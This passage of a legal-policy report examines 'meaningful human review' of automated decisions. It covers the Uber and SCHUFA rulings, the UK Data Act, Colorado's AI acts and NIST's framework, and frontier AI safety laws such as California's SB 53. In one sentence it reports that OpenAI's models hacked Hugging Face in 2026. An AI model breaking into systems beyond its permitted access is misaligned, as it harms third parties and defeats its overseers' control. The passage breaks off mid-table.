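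Both courts used the guidelines to decide which automated decisions affect drivers "significantly", but they reached very different answers. The district court emphasised the guidelines' references to exclusion and to a prolonged or permanent impact, and thought that assigning rides, setting fares and temporarily blocking accounts did not affect drivers significantly. The appeal court found that all of these did, because they determine whether a driver can earn a living. Both courts excluded an Ola system that only alerted staff to irregularities.

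The guidelines helped the companies in one respect, because the appeal court relied partly on them when it limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, objects that the guidelines do not expressly exclude partly automated decisions. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data-protection authority, which granted a request for information in 2020 even though the decision in question was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, people lose some rights when a human meaningfully reviews the decision. The fourth Uber driver, for instance, lost both the claim to an explanation and the claim about the deactivation.

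The drivers who won also had trouble enforcing their rights. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not giving two drivers the information they were owed, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

The appeal court could have reached the same result without the guidelines by reasoning from the purpose of Article 22, which would protect nobody if any signature were enough to avoid it. Other courts have insisted on human judgment without relying on data-protection guidance. In 2019 an Italian administrative court considered an algorithm that had sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. Biber reports that the court allowed automation only "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role" in public administration, based on the Italian constitution and the European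 Convention on Human Rights. So the guidelines probably supplied the detail of the Dutch test, such as the reviewer's competence, more than the basic idea.

### SCHUFA and the decision behind the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a different way around Article 22, in which one company produces a score and another takes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. In 2018 a person with a negative score asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA explained only the basics and treated the rest as a trade secret. Hesse's data-protection authority declined to act, and the applicant sued. An administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the CJEU in October 2021. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) followed on 7 December 2023.

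SCHUFA did not itself refuse loans, and lenders' staff could in principle ignore its score. If the score was only preparation for the lender's decision, SCHUFA had made no decision. If the lender's staff also had some say, the lender's decision was not solely automated, and Article 22 would have applied to neither company.

Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out the three conditions the Court considered: a decision about an individual, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. The dispute was mainly over the first. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders use the scores. A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* notes the Court's concern that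 a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection and let companies circumvent Article 22. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether a German law on scoring could provide an exception.

The Court drew these reasons from the regulation's wording and purpose, not from the guidelines' test of human involvement. It agreed with the Working Party that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, but it went further than the guidelines on loans. In the guidelines' example, a loan decision is not solely automated if a person makes it using an automatically produced profile. After SCHUFA, the profile itself can be the prohibited decision if that person relies on it heavily enough.

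This makes it harder to rely on a reviewer's formal powers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that even an organisation that satisfies the AI Act's oversight rules may still be taking automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The test after SCHUFA is whether the earlier automated result was decisive, even if the person responsible had real power to depart from it. On this reading, a lender could give its reviewers training, authority and an override button and still fall under Article 22 because they almost always follow the score. The argument is most convincing where a separate company produces the score, as SCHUFA did, because the judgment did not concern a lender that runs its own model.

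Decisions by other authorities and courts help to locate the boundary:

| Case | What people did | Solely automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, three drivers | A risk team reviewed alerts, but could not show that it influenced the result | Yes |
| Uber, fourth driver | Staff interviewed the driver before deactivation | No |
| Glovo, Italian data-protection authority | Staff set the system's parameters and corrected a few results | Yes |
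| Amazon, administrative court in Hanover | Supervisors could freely use or ignore draft feedback on warehouse workers | No |
| SCHUFA | Lenders' staff drew strongly on the score | Yes, as to the score itself |

The delivery platform Glovo had something close to human-on-the-loop oversight. The Italian authority did not accept this as human involvement in the individual decisions, though the approach may be sensible for many systems.

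### The 2026 fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data-protection authority CNIL, traces the case to a complaint that a French human-rights association filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL passed the complaint to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently deactivated them for low ratings.

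Uber disputes this, saying that suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated decisions to deactivate drivers permanently, according to the Reuters report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal and that only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine.

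Because the authority found no human involvement at all, it did not have to decide how much is enough. A pending collective claim could test the scope of Article 22 further. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a drivers' foundation argues that Uber also breaks the law by setting pay and allocating rides automatically. If the claim succeeded, Uber would probably need one of the exceptions, because no employee could approve every ride offer before the passenger gave up waiting.

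### The United Kingdom's statutory definition

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The guidelines' key word, "meaningful", is now in the statute. It probably came from the guidelines, since the UK's data-protection authority belonged to the Working Party.

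The same Act weakened the rule that the guidelines were meant to protect. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the Act now allows solely automated decisions by default, unless they use special categories of data such as health records. It therefore permits most consumer credit scoring and predictions of reoffending. The organisation must inform people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A lender in London that offers these safeguards can now refuse loans automatically without meeting any of the three EU exceptions.

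The Act does not specify what a reviewer must be able to do. The responsible minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, and could adopt the guidelines' requirements of authority and competence or set a looser standard. The definition also affects access to information, because the UK right to learn about the logic of a decision now applies only if the decision is solely automated and significant enough for the safeguards to apply.

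In the EU, Article 22 was still in force in September 2026, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*. The European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to reword the article as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The guidelines are stricter, because they do not treat automation as "necessary" for a contract if an effective, less intrusive method exists.

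### Can people catch the machine's mistakes?

The legal test assumes that a competent reviewer with enough authority will notice mistakes, but automation bias is a reason to doubt this. Biber cites the public-administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who discuss two causes of this bias: people see automated systems as inherently superior, and they are reluctant to do demanding mental work.

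Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias in experiments published in 2022. They gave people in the Netherlands a hypothetical decision and a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In samples of 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

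The results are only partly reassuring. A reviewer who trusts software no more than they would trust an expert may still trust it too much, and judging a hypothetical case is very different from reviewing 80 files a day, as each of the lender's reviewers does.

Evidence from real systems is harder to interpret. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. Of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker, 14 had a low or non-specific risk rating. Biber presents this as a warning about over-reliance. The ratings failed these women, but the figures don't show whether officers doubted the ratings or what would have happened without the system. If most women who report violence receive a low rating, many of the deaths will be in that group even if the system is useful.

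The number of mistakes corrected depends heavily on the reviewers' habits. Suppose 60 of the lender's 600 daily refusals are mistakes. Reviewers accept 80% of refusals without really checking them, and find 70% of the mistakes in the files they do check. They would correct about eight mistakes a day and miss 52. The lender could still truthfully state that a trained person with the power to overturn refusals had handled every file.

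### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks such rules can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, published in a journal in 2022) examines 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, most notably the GDPR, and at least twelve of those give people a right to human intervention afterwards.

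Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so requiring it makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable without fixing it. The agency and the software company can then blame the employee who approved the result, although that employee had little chance of spotting the problem. On this view, the lender's reviewers make things worse, because without them the directors might have had to ask whether the model was good enough to use.

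The Uber ruling partly answers the concern that oversight rules legitimise weak processes. The court examined the company's claim of human review and rejected it, so in that case the rule exposed a weak process. But the drivers needed a union, lawyers and an appeal to get that ruling, and most people who receive an automated refusal have none of these. A company with better records might also have won, even if its reviewers were no more attentive than Uber's.

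Abolishing human review would not solve the problem either. If the system has misread a payslip, the applicant needs someone who can correct the error, and a reviewer who catches eight of 60 mistakes still helps eight people. The objection is strongest where an organisation uses human review as a reason not to test the system itself.

Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval. This procedure suits a welfare office better than a private lender, which doesn't answer to voters and will want to keep its model secret, but the demand for evidence could apply to both.

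The lender could, for example, mix 100 refusals it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' normal files without identifying them, and stop the refusal letters for those cases from going out. If the reviewers behaved as in the calculation above, they would catch about 14. The lender would then know that its review was weak before any real applicant depended on it, and could give staff more time or hide the model's recommendation until they had formed their own view. The data-protection guidelines already recommend that organisations use their impact assessments to record the degree of human involvement, but they do not recommend a test like this.

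## The NIST framework in the laws of Colorado, Texas and other US states

The best-known US framework, from the federal standards agency NIST, lets organisations decide what human oversight should involve, whereas under Europe's data-protection guidelines a reviewer counts only if they have real influence on the decision. Colorado wrote the NIST framework into a statute in 2024 and repealed the statute two years later, before it took effect. The replacement does not mention NIST, but it defines meaningful human review in more detail than the EU's AI Act or the UK's data law. Texas and Montana still have laws that refer to outside frameworks.

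### What the framework asks of an organisation

Congress told NIST in 2020 to develop a voluntary framework for AI risk, and NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and decides who is responsible for what. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests the system for errors, bias and other problems. Under Manage, it decides which risks to deal with first and acts on them. NIST divides these functions into 72 short statements of what an organisation should achieve.

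Three of these statements deal most directly with human oversight. Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define people's roles in working with and overseeing AI systems. Map 3.5 calls for the organisation to define, assess and document its oversight processes. Manage 2.4 calls for a way to override, disengage or switch off a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, and for people who know they are responsible for doing so.

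An appendix on human-AI interaction explains why NIST does not go further. Human-AI arrangements range from fully manual to fully autonomous, and some systems, such as models that compress video, may not need human oversight. The appendix also warns that a person and an AI system working together can, in some conditions, make more biased decisions than either would alone.

The framework sets no minimum standard for compliance. NIST does not certify organisations, and it leaves each one to decide how much risk is acceptable. The lender with 2,000 applications a day could follow Map 3.5 by documenting either that reviewers open every file or that they check a 5% sample. This flexibility suits a voluntary guide for hospitals, banks and video services alike, but it is awkward in a statute that rewards companies for complying with the guide, because a court then has to decide what compliance means.

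ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Compliance is easier to check than with the NIST framework because an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the requirements. The certificate covers the management system and not the individual AI models, so a certified lender can still have an unfair model.

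NIST has added to the framework since 2023, notably with a profile on generative AI in July 2024. A year later, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Because Colorado's 2024 act referred to the latest version of the framework instead of copying its wording, such revisions by a federal agency could have changed what counted as compliance in Colorado without a vote in the state legislature.

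### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado AI Act became law on 17 May 2024. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. They had to guard against algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful differences, intended or not, in how a system affected groups of people.

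The act referred to NIST's framework in two provisions, and following the framework was not enough by itself under either. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme that was reasonable given NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework, and given their own size and the systems they used. Companies also had an affirmative defence against the state's attorney general if they had found and cured the violation themselves, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and were otherwise in compliance with a recognised framework.

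The act also gave people a right to appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. It did not define human review, so glancing at the score and confirming it might have been enough.

None of this took effect. Legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. Federal Executive Order 14365 then singled out the act as an example of excessive state regulation. In April 2026, the AI company xAI sued to block it. According to the National Law Review, xAI and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement, which it did on 27 April.

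A working group set up by the governor had already published a draft replacement bill in March, the Colorado AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). In *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, Boudjalis describes it as a shift from rules about internal governance to rules about disclosure. Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May. The House voted for it 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and the governor signed it on 14 May.

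### What the 2026 act dropped

The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. Companies must tell people that they use it. After an adverse outcome, they have 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it.

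The law firm Davis Polk lists what the legislature left out, including the mandatory risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. The legislature also dropped the affirmative defence for following NIST's framework. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports instead that deployers must still run risk programmes and that the defence is still available. The enacted text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no such duty or defence, and it names neither NIST nor ISO. It states twice that complying with the act is no defence to breaking another law. A company that relied on the mistaken summary could spend heavily on a NIST programme and learn only in court that the programme did not give it this defence.

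### What counts as meaningful human review

The 2026 act defines meaningful human review as review by a person whom the deployer designates and who meets five conditions:

- **Authority.** The reviewer can approve, modify or override the decision. A junior employee who may only pass complaints to a manager does not qualify.
- **Evidence.** The reviewer considers relevant primary evidence that is available. For the lender, this would probably include the applicant's payslips as well as the score calculated from them.
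- **Training.** The deployer has trained the reviewer to conduct the review.
- **Independence from the machine.** The reviewer "does not default to the system output".
- **Information.** The reviewer can find out the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it. The developer need not reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

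The fourth condition addresses rubber-stamping. Under it, a reviewer who accepts every recommendation by default has not conducted a meaningful review. This goes further than the awareness of automation bias that the EU's AI Act calls for. Rubber-stamping is hard to prove, however, because a reviewer who confirms 95 refusals out of 100 may be defaulting to the system, or the system may be right 95% of the time.

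The right to such a review is much narrower than the definition. People get a review only if they ask for one after an adverse outcome that the technology materially influenced. The deployer has to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", whereas the test in the 2024 act was whether human review was technically feasible. A person could feasibly review almost any loan refusal, but a lender might well argue that reviewing a refused $300 loan would cost more than the loan would earn.

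Applicants can have factual errors corrected, such as a misread income, but not scores or predictions. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so applicants cannot sue under it. Until 2030, a company generally has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

Suppose one in twenty of the lender's 600 daily refusals leads to a request for review. At six minutes per file, the 30 reviews would take three hours a day. If reading the primary evidence and writing up the reasons takes 45 minutes per file, the reviews would take 22.5 hours a day. That would require about three full-time reviewers, still far fewer than the 25 the lender would need to check every application.

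California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day, apply only where technology makes a significant decision without human involvement, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Involvement counts if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. A company in California can therefore avoid the rules by involving such a person before the decision is made, much as it could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In Colorado, involving a person beforehand does not remove the duty to offer a review afterwards if the output still materially influenced the decision.

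### The attorney general's rules

The act required the attorney general to write rules on the review by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law filed the first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), on 11 August. It issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, according to Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026).

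The August draft turned the five conditions into a procedure. Wherever feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. Management could not steer the reviewer or retaliate against them; the EU's Platform Work Directive gives overseers similar protection. Automated decision-making technology could not assist in the review, so a company could not have a second model check the first. The deployer had 45 days to respond with reasons specific to the case, and had to keep a record of who reviewed it, when, and with what evidence. The law firm Seyfarth warned that the draft might require "significantly more compliance infrastructure" than the statute alone suggests. The October revision may have softened some of these details.

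Under the draft, a deployer would weigh seven factors to decide whether a review was commercially reasonable, including the harm to the person, whether it could be reversed, the cost of the review and the company's size. The deployer would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was not commercially reasonable. The draft presumed that a review was commercially reasonable where someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. The department's example was a tenant whose landlord refuses to renew a lease. A refused consumer loan would probably not qualify for this presumption.

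Another example in the August draft would have weakened the review considerably. A system refuses a shopper's application for a store credit card at the checkout. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score is below the store's threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This is defensible if a fixed threshold decides the outcome, because no other evidence is relevant. But if a model has learned to treat one group unfairly, a reviewer who checks only that it "functioned as expected" will find nothing wrong.

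Businesses and consumer groups objected to the rules for opposite reasons. Writing about the October draft for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override a decision. That reading leaves out three of the five conditions, including the one against defaulting to the system. EPIC, a privacy organisation, told the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

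Crenshaw had a better argument about when the act applies. The October draft presumed that an output had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objected that this confused correlation with causation, since the presumption would have covered a recruiter who reached the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds. The draft did let companies rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review.

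The adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, still contains a presumption that applies when a system produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree. As in the Dutch Uber case, the company has to prove that its staff affected the decision.

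Enforcement may be lenient at first. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general's office promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but the promise is not binding.

### Texas, Montana and the bills in other states

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, does not require private companies to run a risk programme. It provides a defence for a defendant that discovers its own violation in one of several ways. Discovery through an internal review process counts if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Discovery through testing counts even if the company follows no framework. The defence therefore rewards looking for problems more than following NIST guidance, and a company that learns of the violation only from the attorney general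 cannot use it.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the government's power to restrict computing. Fryc reports that it also requires those who use AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to have a risk-management framework that considers external standards. Because the duty is only to consider these standards, an operator could read NIST's framework, reject most of it and still comply.

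Legislators elsewhere have proposed stronger versions:

| State and bill | What following a framework would do |
|---|---|
| Washington HB 2157 | Create a presumption that the company complies with the bill |
| New York S 1169 | Fulfil a duty, since developers and deployers would have to conform to NIST's framework or a standard designated by the attorney general |
| Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590, Maryland HB 712, Vermont H 792 | Help protect developers and deployers from product-liability suits |

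The product-liability bills would give companies the most protection, because they would limit claims by injured people as well as by the state. They would require more of developers than of deployers. A developer would have to test and audit its system in line with industry best practices, and send the attorney general a data sheet on its intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and test results. A deployer would need only a risk-management framework that incorporates external standards. The lender could therefore meet its requirement with a document, although how its staff use the model may matter as much to applicants as how the developer built it.

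These are proposals, and there is reason for caution about them. Fryc describes the use of voluntary standards in state AI bills as gaining momentum, but Colorado, which started the trend, has since abandoned it.

### An illustration: a lender that follows NIST and still discriminates

Suppose the lender is a finance company that operates in Colorado and Texas and follows all of NIST's framework. The example uses a finance company because the 2024 Colorado act and the Texas law both have special provisions for regulated banks. The lender's model relies heavily on where applicants live, so the company unlawfully refuses 40 creditworthy people from one ethnic group every day, although nobody there intended this.

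| | Colorado, 2024 act (never in effect) | Colorado, 2026 act | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does unintended discrimination break the AI law? | Yes, if the lender failed to take reasonable care | No; existing anti-discrimination law applies | Probably not, because the law requires intent |
| Does following NIST help? | Yes, as a defence if the lender also found and cured the problem | It provides no defence | Only if internal review found the violation |
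| Can a refused applicant get a human review? | Yes, if technically feasible | Yes, if commercially reasonable | The AI law gives no such right |

Under the 2024 text, the lender would have had a complete defence against the attorney general if its own bias tests had revealed the problem and it had fixed the model. If a journalist had revealed the problem first, the lender could not have used that defence, but it could still have argued that it took reasonable care, with its NIST programme as its best evidence. The defence applied only to the attorney general's actions under the act, so it would not have stopped applicants from suing under other laws.

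Under the 2026 text, the lender can be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws. If another company built the model, the court divides the fault between the two companies. A contract in which one company promises to cover the other's liability for the other's own discrimination is void. The lender can still present its NIST programme as evidence of care, but the judge does not have to give it any particular weight.

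The Texas law bans the use of AI with intent to discriminate, and a discriminatory effect alone does not prove intent. The lender would therefore probably win without the framework defence. The defence will seldom matter in discrimination cases, since a company that discriminates on purpose is unlikely to report that it discovered this through an internal review. Federal lending law still applies in both states.

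Human review would help few of the people affected. If one in twenty of the 40 people asks for a review, the reviewers would see two of these cases a day. Even if they overturned both, the other 38 people would still have no loan. The bias tests in NIST's Measure function are much more likely than these reviews to reveal the pattern.

### Why the reference disappeared and the review duty survived

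NIST's framework had a stronger position in Colorado's 2024 act than in the Texas or Montana laws, since it helped to define a duty and also provided a defence. It lost both roles when legislators removed the duties to manage risk and prevent discrimination. The political fight was over those duties, and there is little sign that legislators had rejected the framework itself. Without the duties, the statute had no risk programme that the framework could help to define and no breach of the duty of care for which it could provide a defence.

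The duty to offer human review was easier to retain. The 2024 act already provided for it, and it fits a law based on disclosure, because people who learn why a company refused them will often want to contest the decision. It also costs companies less than a duty to prevent discrimination, since they pay for a review only when someone requests one.

The definition probably draws little from NIST, which asks organisations to describe their oversight without specifying what a reviewer must do. It is much closer to the European data-protection guidelines, which require reviewers to have authority and competence and to consider all the relevant data. Another possible model is Colorado's own privacy rules, in force since 2023, which treat a human as involved in automated processing only if that person meaningfully considers the data or output and has authority to change or influence the result.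 The 2026 act cites neither text as its source, so the similarities at most suggest a connection.

Colorado dropped the rule aimed at patterns across many decisions and kept the one aimed at individual mistakes. An applicant whose payslip was misread is better off under the 2026 act, because the reviewer has to look at the payslip. The 2024 act probably offered more to the 38 people who never ask for a review, at least on paper. The new act does not require the lender to run NIST's bias tests, but the lender has a good reason to run them because it remains liable for discrimination.

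## Frontier AI companies' safety promises and the laws built on them

Colorado's 2024 act would have tied companies to a risk framework that a federal agency wrote. California instead requires the developers of the most capable AI models to write their own safety rules, publish them and follow them. Such developers had already promised governments much of this in 2023 and 2024. After California, New York and Illinois passed similar laws. The federal government still relies mainly on promises, most recently in an accord that six companies signed in September 2026.

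### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, for instance, to have testers try to make their models misbehave, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and to report on what their models can and cannot do. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* notes that the commitments were to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House did not set up a way to monitor compliance with them.

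The pledges contain little about human oversight. The closest they come is a general commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each of the 480 items separately. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

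The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

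The study measures disclosure more than conduct. A company may protect its model weights well without disclosing how, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence. Some high scores also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models of that kind. It is also unclear whether the pledges changed anything, since Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better than those of later signatories.

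At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds for risks the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether it has kept a general promise to protect children or advance privacy.

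### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework typically names a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks without human help. For each one, it sets a threshold, describes the tests that show whether a model has reached it, and lists the safeguards the company must then have in place. Its oversight provisions cover who reviews the results, who approves a release, what the board is told and who can stop the work.

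Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. The companies' versions from spring 2025 divide the work of oversight differently:

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation | Staff report on the model's capabilities and safeguards |
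| Decision | Company leadership, which can reject the recommendation | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Board | A committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | The two decision-makers must inform the board before going ahead |
| Halting | Stops development at the "critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards | Withdraws a model or pauses training if required safeguards and stopgaps both fall short |

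Anthropic's arrangement makes it easier to identify who is responsible, because a named officer shares the decision. OpenAI's gives the board clearer power to overrule management. At both companies, the executives who can halt a model are also responsible for making the business succeed, so they have a reason to interpret ambiguous test results favorably.

This kind of oversight is close to human-in-command, because people decide whether the company trains or releases a model. Nobody approves the model's individual answers. If the lender with 2,000 applications a day built its system on one of these models, the developer's framework would not give a refused applicant anyone to appeal to.

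Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it acknowledges this publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short from the third version of its policy. It argued that a pause by one developer would achieve little if the others carried on. That may well be right, but it means that Anthropic gave up the promise under the competitive pressure it was supposed to withstand. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls both companies' policies serious efforts but points out that each company sets its own thresholds and level of transparency.

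### California's SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts. In July 2025 SB 1047's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added transparency duties to a new bill, SB 53, that drew on the group's recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

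The main duties apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

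Those headings closely match the Seoul commitments and the frameworks that companies were already publishing. The statute adds a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. It does not specify where a company must set its thresholds, whom it must appoint or when it must halt. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission to make the change.

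Under a law like this, a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can violate. Whether it has violated one can also depend heavily on the wording. In a February 2026 dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous but that it did not require those safeguards in this case.

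SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The rule on risk management could also cover statements about promises outside the framework, such as a public claim to be honouring a pledge to the White House.

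Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that Wiener considers this gap a mistake. The law probably did not apply because it defines critical safety incidents mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, and a break-in at another company may involve none of these.

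California's AI safety law might have been stricter without the companies' influence. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the law and dropped provisions on safety and liability after the technology industry lobbied them. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030.

### New York, Illinois and the EU code of practice

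The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois share three elements: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers of a similar size to those covered by California's SB 53 but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a safety officer approved a release, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. But if auditors compare a company's conduct only with its own framework, a company with a weak framework will pass easily.

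The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary but supports binding duties in the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Signatories write a safety framework, send it to the Commission's AI Office and assign responsibility for board-level oversight, risk management and checking that the process works.

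Signing the code is optional, but the duties in the Act that it covers apply to everyone who sells such models in the EU. A developer that follows the code can use it to show compliance, though without a presumption of conformity. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to demonstrate compliance some other way. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
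|---|---|---|---|
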